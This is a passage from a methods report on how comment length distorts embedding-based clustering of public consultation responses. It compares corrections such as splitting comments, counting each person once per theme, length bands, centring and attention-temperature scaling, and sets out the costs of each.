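In one experiment, Blair and colleagues tested clusters directly. For three Remesh discussions, they averaged the embeddings of each participant's comments and used k-means to divide the participants into 3, 5, 8 or 10 clusters. They calculated how often people agreed with comments from their own cluster and subtracted how often they agreed with comments from other clusters. Random clusters would give a difference of about zero.

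With the original sentence-T5-XL, the difference averaged 5.6 percentage points over the 12 combinations of discussion and number of clusters, so ordinary embeddings grouped people only slightly by what they agreed with. Retraining raised the average to 6.7 points, and the projection raised it to 6.6. The gain from retraining was statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.8 points, but that interval is probably too narrow because the 12 results come from only three groups of people. The projection's gain could easily have been due to chance, even though the researchers had learned the projection from votes in the same discussions.

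A large improvement on hard comparisons thus improved the clusters only slightly. The researchers didn't break the results down by comment length, and averaging each person's comments could reintroduce an effect of length, since someone who wrote six comments has a smoother average than someone who wrote one. The amount of disagreement in a discussion also limits what any clustering can achieve. There was little in the discussion about the right to assemble. People agreed with about 78% of the comments from their own cluster, but with the original encoder, this was never more than 4.5 points above their agreement with comments from other clusters.

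## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

Most consultations have no votes to learn from, and few councils will retrain an encoder. An analyst who has only the comments can still change the text that goes into the encoder, group the comments differently, or adjust the embeddings. Most of the evidence for these corrections comes from related tasks such as topic modelling. Some of the corrections can create a new length effect while removing the old one.

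### Add the question to each answer

Short answers often omit their subject, so Jiang and colleagues put the survey question in front of each answer before embedding it. They picked the words for the topic labels from the answers alone, which kept the question's words out. With BERTopic's default encoder, topic coherence rose from 0.09 to 0.12, averaged over 18 runs that varied the number of topics and the random starting point.

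Coherence here compares how often two of a topic's top words occur in the same answer with how often they would by chance:

coherence(x, y) = log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ] / −log p(x, y)

If "rent" and "housing" each occur in 2% of answers and together in 0.2%, the pair scores 0.26. A pair that occurs together only as often as chance predicts scores 0, and the maximum is 1, so a rise of 0.03 is small. The rise also doesn't show that the topics separated views better. On Station Street, "ban" and "parking" would occur together in comments from both sides, so a cluster that mixed supporters with opponents could score well.

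Adding the question to every answer makes all the answers more alike, especially short ones, because the added text is the same for everyone. The question and its markers add 16 words, which make up 94% of the text for a one-word answer but 14% for a 100-word one. The toy model can show this effect if the question's words contain the common part and their own fixed noise, but no view. The table also includes a four-word prefix, such as "On the car ban:".

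| Two comments | Answer alone | Four-word prefix | 16-word question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 words, unrelated views | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 5 and 100 words, same view | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 100 and 100 words, unrelated views | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Adding the full question changes the two short comments from the furthest-apart pair to the closest, even though their views are unrelated. With the short prefix, all three pairs are nearly the same distance apart, so it may be best to name the subject in as few words as possible.

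Including the question helps mainly because attention uses it to give "income" a more specific vector. The toy model leaves this out, so real encoders may do better than the table implies. BERTopic assigned more answers to a topic when the question was included, but crowding alone could cause that, because HDBSCAN keeps comments in dense areas.

### Split long comments into points

If an analyst splits every comment into sentences or separate points, the texts differ much less in length. A comment about buses, deliveries, parking and roadworks can then contribute to all four clusters instead of being placed between them.

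In *The GDN-CC Dataset*, Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting opinions affects how well they cluster, using answers to France's Grand Débat. Annotators divided 1,231 contributions into 2,285 single-topic units, with one to eleven units per contribution. Language models then rewrote each unit so that it made sense alone, and the annotators corrected the results. When the researchers clustered the units with UMAP and HDBSCAN, the average silhouette score was 0.46 for the original wording and 0.59 for the rewritten versions.

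Those scores measure only the benefit of rewriting. To test splitting, the researchers had a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, compare a pair of units from the same cluster with a pair of whole contributions from the same cluster. It rated the units as more coherent 84% of the time. Part of that result may come from the texts themselves, because two single-topic passages are easier to match than two comments that each cover several topics.

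The researchers controlled for this when they tested rewriting. They showed the model only the original wording of the comments, grouped either by embeddings of that wording or by embeddings of the rewritten versions. The model chose the second grouping 90% of the time, so rewriting seems to have improved the grouping by theme. The researchers did not check whether people in the same cluster agreed with each other.

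The study also leaves out the shortest comments. Lequeu and colleagues excluded contributions of fewer than 30 characters, and "Cars should stay." has 17.

### Who gets counted after splitting?

Splitting comments gives people who write more a larger share of the data. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and AI-written answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The human answers had a median of 12 words and one theme, while the AI-written ones had 31 words and four themes. After splitting, someone who pasted in a chatbot's answer would typically count four times as much as someone who typed their own.

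The analyst can correct for this when counting. Suppose again that 20 residents each write one line about the poor bus service, and 40 others each make four points, including one about the buses. Splitting the comments produces 180 points, 60 of them about the buses.

| What the council counts | Share for the bus service |
|---|---|
| Points | 60 of 180, or 33% |
| People, each with one vote divided equally among their points | 30 of 60, or 50% |
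| People who mention the subject at all | 60 of 60, or 100% |

The last row shows how many people are concerned about the buses. The middle row is useful if the shares have to add up to 100%. Counting points mostly gives more weight to people who write more.

*Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem in its dashboard for an EU consultation on consumer protection online. When the dashboard breaks a topic down by country or type of participant, it counts each submission once, however many of its passages mention the topic.

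Weighting after clustering doesn't undo the influence of long comments on the clusters. HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size is a number of texts, so one person who makes the same complaint in ten sentences could produce a cluster alone. The analyst should check how many different people contributed to each cluster.

Splitting also turns filler into separate texts. Many people thank the council in words similar to the bus driver's, so these sentences can form a dense cluster. An analyst will easily recognize "Thank you for consulting us" as filler, but could report a cluster of sentences like "I have lived here for thirty years" as an opinion group of long-term residents.

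Bertaglia and colleagues told their language model to return nothing for signatures, headings and procedural text. It returned nothing for 33.6% of the passages, and they suspect this instruction was partly why. The figure doesn't separate filler from passages containing a point the model missed.

Their software also filters paragraphs from PDF attachments before the model reads them, using the score

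0.55 × length + 0.45 × letters − 0.35 × digits

Each part of the score lies between 0 and 1, and a paragraph normally needs an overall score of 0.5 to pass. A paragraph with a length score near zero can reach only 0.45, however clear it is. The software keeps up to 60 of a document's best paragraphs even if they score below 0.5. It also skips the filter for answers typed into the web form and sends them whole to the model. Without these exceptions, a filter meant to remove bad scans would also remove short objections.

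### Are the extracted claims faithful?

A sentence taken out of a comment may lose its meaning. "That would finish us off" could refer to a ban or to dropping it. A language model can rewrite the sentence to restore the missing subject, but it may also add other content. Lequeu and colleagues examined 100 rewritten units that annotators had to correct. In 72% of the errors, the model had added analysis or a conclusion that the participant hadn't written, although it had been instructed not to.

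Training on corrected examples helped a lot. Gemma-2-9b, which the researchers had trained this way, added such material in 2% of its rewrites, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Gemma still misrepresented 12% of the units, mostly by oversimplifying them. That could matter if a resident wants the council to drop the ban unless the buses run more often, and the rewrite says only that the resident wants the ban dropped.

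One argument for rewriting is fairness. Lequeu and colleagues cite evidence that how clearly people write is related to their social and economic status, so putting everyone's points in the same style could keep less practised writers from being grouped by how they write. They acknowledge that rewriting can erase sentiment and a participant's own voice.

Exact quotation is a safer way to preserve what people wrote. Bertaglia and colleagues required at least one verbatim quote for every topic the model extracted, and 99.1% of the quotes matched the source in an exact or approximate search. A match shows that the quoted words are genuine, but not that the topic fits them or that the model found every point. Of the 4,324 submissions in the dashboard, 137 had no extracted topic, and the researchers don't report how long those were.

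None of this tests fragments such as "not enough", which are unclear when quoted exactly and can't be made clearer without guessing what the participant meant. In Hiroshima, a language model wrongly turned an answer about bulky waste into a wish for digital applications. A council could leave answers of a few words unchanged and have someone read the unclear ones alongside the question.

Extracted claims still need clustering, because a model will phrase the same claim in many ways. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) embedded its extracted claims with all-mpnet-base-v2 and merged the most similar ones, which left 9,332 clusters for a collection about US elections. It narrowed these to 1,022, and reviewers then moved misplaced claims, split some clusters and merged others to produce a final list of 594. Claims vary less in length than comments do, so length should affect this clustering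 less, but the manual work is considerable.

### Let a language model assign several themes

A language model can also sort answers without embeddings. In *Dynamic Surveys* (Lei, Ladenburg and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o compares each new answer with the existing themes, adds it to every theme that fits and creates new themes for anything left over. An answer that makes two points can therefore count towards two themes.

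Lei and colleagues tried this in two surveys with 93 students in total. The model made 123 assignments to 15 themes, and the researchers gave each assignment 1 point for a strong fit, 0.5 for a weak one and 0 for none. The average score was 88.9 out of 100, and scores for individual themes ranged from 50 to 100.

That score penalises answers placed in the wrong theme but not answers missing from the right one, so it wouldn't fall if the model missed a participant's point. The themes may also depend on who answers first, because the model builds them as answers arrive. Many of the themes were subjects, such as interviews and training, that people with opposite views could share. A council would need to ask for themes that state positions, such as "drop the ban because of deliveries".

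*AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) suggests that language models could suit short survey answers, because they can use a general description of the context where earlier classifiers struggled. But it notes that few researchers had tested them on this task. Lei and colleagues don't report their scores by length.

### Compare only comments of similar length

Liu and Shu recommend handling length directly, and their main correction doesn't change the embeddings. They divided the Reddit comments into five length bands, with cutoffs at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words. For each group and month, they calculated the average similarity within each band, then averaged the five results equally. If a group's comments got shorter, more of them fell into the lower bands, but those bands gained no weight in the average.

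The supposed difference between conservatives and liberals shrank under all three encoders:

| Encoder | All lengths together | Within length bands |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 3.96 | 1.09 |
| BGE | 2.63 | 0.44 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The figures are in standard deviations of the monthly scores. Only the 3.96 was statistically significant, so the DeBERTa row is the important one.

The equivalent for a cluster map would be to cluster each band separately, which Liu and Shu didn't try. A view held by people who write at different lengths would then appear in several maps, and someone would have to match up the copies. Five bands with eight clusters each give 40 clusters to compare. Matching them by the distance between their average embeddings would bring the length effect back, because those averages differ partly in length. It is safer to have people read a sample from each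 cluster and match the views by hand.

Small groups can also disappear. If 40 people share an unusual view and are spread evenly over five bands, each band contains eight of them, too few to form a cluster in HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 10.

Wider bands avoid this but leave more of the length effect in place. Liu and Shu's lowest band would be too wide for many surveys, because it groups one-word answers with 15-word ones. In the toy model, the similarity between two comments with unrelated views rises from 0.09 to 0.52 over that range.

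### Subtract the average embedding

Centring subtracts the average embedding from each comment's embedding to remove what all comments share, but it leaves the distances between them unchanged. K-means uses only distances, so it finds the same clusters with or without centring if it starts from the same comments. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) tried centring without rescaling on five encoders in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, and average scores on several hundred benchmark tasks changed by at most 0.14 percentage points.

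Centring changes the clusters if the software then scales each vector back to unit length or uses cosine similarity, which has the same effect. BERTopic's default UMAP settings use cosine. Centring followed by either step can do real damage, as Liu and Shu found with the short stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

Without centring, the stories written with an AI idea were more alike than those written without AI by 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations, depending on the encoder. After centring and rescaling, the stories written with an AI idea wrongly appeared less alike than the others under all three encoders, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations.

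The reversal happened because the stories with an AI idea were closer to the overall average, so subtracting the average left them with very short vectors. Rescaling stretched these to full length and magnified small differences. Suppose that four comments have these vectors after centring:

| Pair | Vectors after centring | Distance | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the average | (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) | 0.14 | 1.41 |
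| Far from the average | (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, −0.1) | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The first pair started closer together than the second but ends up more than three times as far apart. In a consultation, long comments that raise many issues tend to lie near the average, so centring and rescaling could scatter them almost at random. Liu and Shu measured each story's squared distance from its group's average without rescaling, and got the right answer for the stories, a difference of 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations.

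### Remove the leading directions

A related method removes only the part of each embedding that lies along the common direction. If u is the average embedding scaled to unit length, each embedding e becomes e − (e·u)u, which the software then rescales. Ren and colleagues tried this on 38 encoders. Classification results clearly improved for 29 and clearly worsened for none, although the researchers had deliberately added encoders likely to benefit.

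Averaged over all task types, the score rose by only 0.62 percentage points for a large E5 encoder and 0.23 for BGE, and it fell by 0.05 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, BERTopic's default. The average embedding from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has a magnitude of 0.19, compared with 0.85 for the E5 encoder, so there is little to remove.

None of those tasks measured the length effect, and the method was unreliable on Reddit. When Liu and Shu removed DeBERTa's leading direction, the political difference was 15.1 standard deviations if the analysis started in 2019 and −2.3 if it started in 2021. Length affects more than one direction. After centring, the new leading direction accounted for 56% of the average similarity, and its contribution still correlated with comment length at 0.84.

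Whitening, a stronger correction, rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. It lowered the scores of all five encoders on which Ren and colleagues tried it, by 0.64 to 5.18 points. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh, 2024) argues that embeddings spread evenly in all directions can't also form clusters, which would explain the drop. If supporters and opponents of the car ban lie at opposite ends of one direction, the embeddings vary a lot along it. Whitening shrinks that direction and enlarges others that contain mostly noise.

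### Remove length from the embeddings

A more targeted correction removes only what word count can predict. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) did this for a large collection of titles. For each entry eⱼ of a title with n words, the model was

eⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼ log n + γⱼ (log n)² + remainder

The procedure subtracts the fitted part and rescales the remainder. The squared term lets the fit capture features that very short and very long texts share but medium ones lack, as in the U-shape on Reddit. After the correction, similarity no longer rose with title length across the whole collection. Among titles from the same field and twenty-year period, however, the length gradient fell only from 0.036 to 0.021, because the correction removes just the pattern common to the whole collection.

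Fan and colleagues used a more general method, linear erasure, to remove information about a text's source from its embedding. The method changes the embeddings as little as possible while removing all their correlation with the unwanted label. Erasing the source this way doubled the match between clusters and policy areas. The method needs a label for every text, which is easy to get for length, but the researchers didn't test it on length. It worked best where the unwanted feature dominated the embeddings' leading direction, and length may not dominate that direction in every encoder.

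Both methods can also remove part of a view. Take the example in which 140 of 200 short comments support the ban and 140 of 200 long ones oppose it. Put every supporter at 1 and every opponent at −1 on a scale of views. The average is 0.4 for short comments and −0.4 for long ones, and removing length subtracts these averages:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Short, for the ban | 1 | 0.6 |
| Long, for the ban | 1 | 1.4 |
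| Short, against | −1 | −1.4 |
| Long, against | −1 | −0.6 |

Supporters who wrote at different lengths are now 0.8 apart, although they hold the same view. The distance between short supporting comments and long opposing ones has fallen from 2 to 1.2. The two sides remain separate here, but a weaker view could be hard to detect among the other differences between comments. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this risk for any content correlated with the erased feature.

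### Change the encoder or its attention

Switching encoders is easy and, as the Reddit results show, can matter a great deal. But a larger encoder isn't necessarily better. In the childcare survey, coherence fell from 0.09 to 0.07 with the larger OpenAI encoder, so analysts would have to test each candidate on their own comments.

Zhou and colleagues instead adjusted existing encoders without retraining them. Their method, TempScale, divides the attention scores by a temperature below 1 before the encoder turns them into weights. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 normally get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. At a temperature of 0.5, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12, so each token draws on fewer others and attention smooths the text less.

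Across five encoders and 43 datasets, scores rose by an average of 0.94%. The average gain on clustering tasks was 1.47%, most of it from one encoder:

| Encoder | Clustering score before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 33.04 | 33.28 | +0.73% |
| GTR | 38.65 | 39.52 | +2.26% |
| GIST | 44.77 | 44.66 | −0.25% |
| BGE | 45.80 | 45.79 | −0.01% |
| E5 | 38.82 | 40.62 | +4.62% |

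Without E5, the average would be about 0.7%. These figures may also be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose each encoder's temperature from seven options based on performance on a task.

The method will probably bring only modest gains. It changes attention but still averages the token vectors, and averaging alone makes long comments more alike. It also applies the same temperature to short and long texts. If the temperature is too low, each token draws almost entirely on one other token and loses its context.

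Zhou and colleagues' formula for the ceiling on σₐ, the number that limits how much token differences survive a layer of attention, also suggests that lowering the temperature helps little. Temperature affects only the factor √(1 + e^(−2σₛ²)), which is 1.07 at σₛ = 1 and can't fall below 1. Lowering the temperature therefore raises the ceiling by about 3% at most, while going from 5 tokens to 100 more than halves it. The formula is an approximation, so the real smoothing could change more than this, but the clustering gains suggest that the practical benefit is usually small. An analyst who uses a commercial encoder over the internet can't change its attention at all.

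### Which correction for which failure?

Short and long comments fail in different ways, so an analyst may need more than one correction.

| Correction | Failure it addresses | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add the question or a short prefix | A short answer leaves out its subject | Shared words pull short answers together |
| Split comments into sentences | A comment's points dilute each other, or truncation removes the last ones | Filler clusters, and extra weight for people who write more |
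| Extract and rewrite claims | Separate sentences don't make sense alone | Added or lost meaning, and a lot of checking |
| Count each person once per theme | Long comments count several times | Shares no longer add up to 100% |
| Let a language model assign several themes | Each comment can join only one cluster | Missed points are hard to notice |
| Cluster within length bands | Length separates people who share a view | Matching clusters by hand, and losing small groups |
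| Centre and rescale | All comments look alike because of a common direction | Can reverse real differences and leave a U-shaped length effect |
| Remove length from the embeddings | Similarity follows word count across the collection | Weakens a view if one side writes more |
| Switch encoders | The current encoder is very sensitive to length | New tests for every collection |
| Lower the attention temperature | Attention smooths long texts too much | Small gains, and no use with most commercial encoders |
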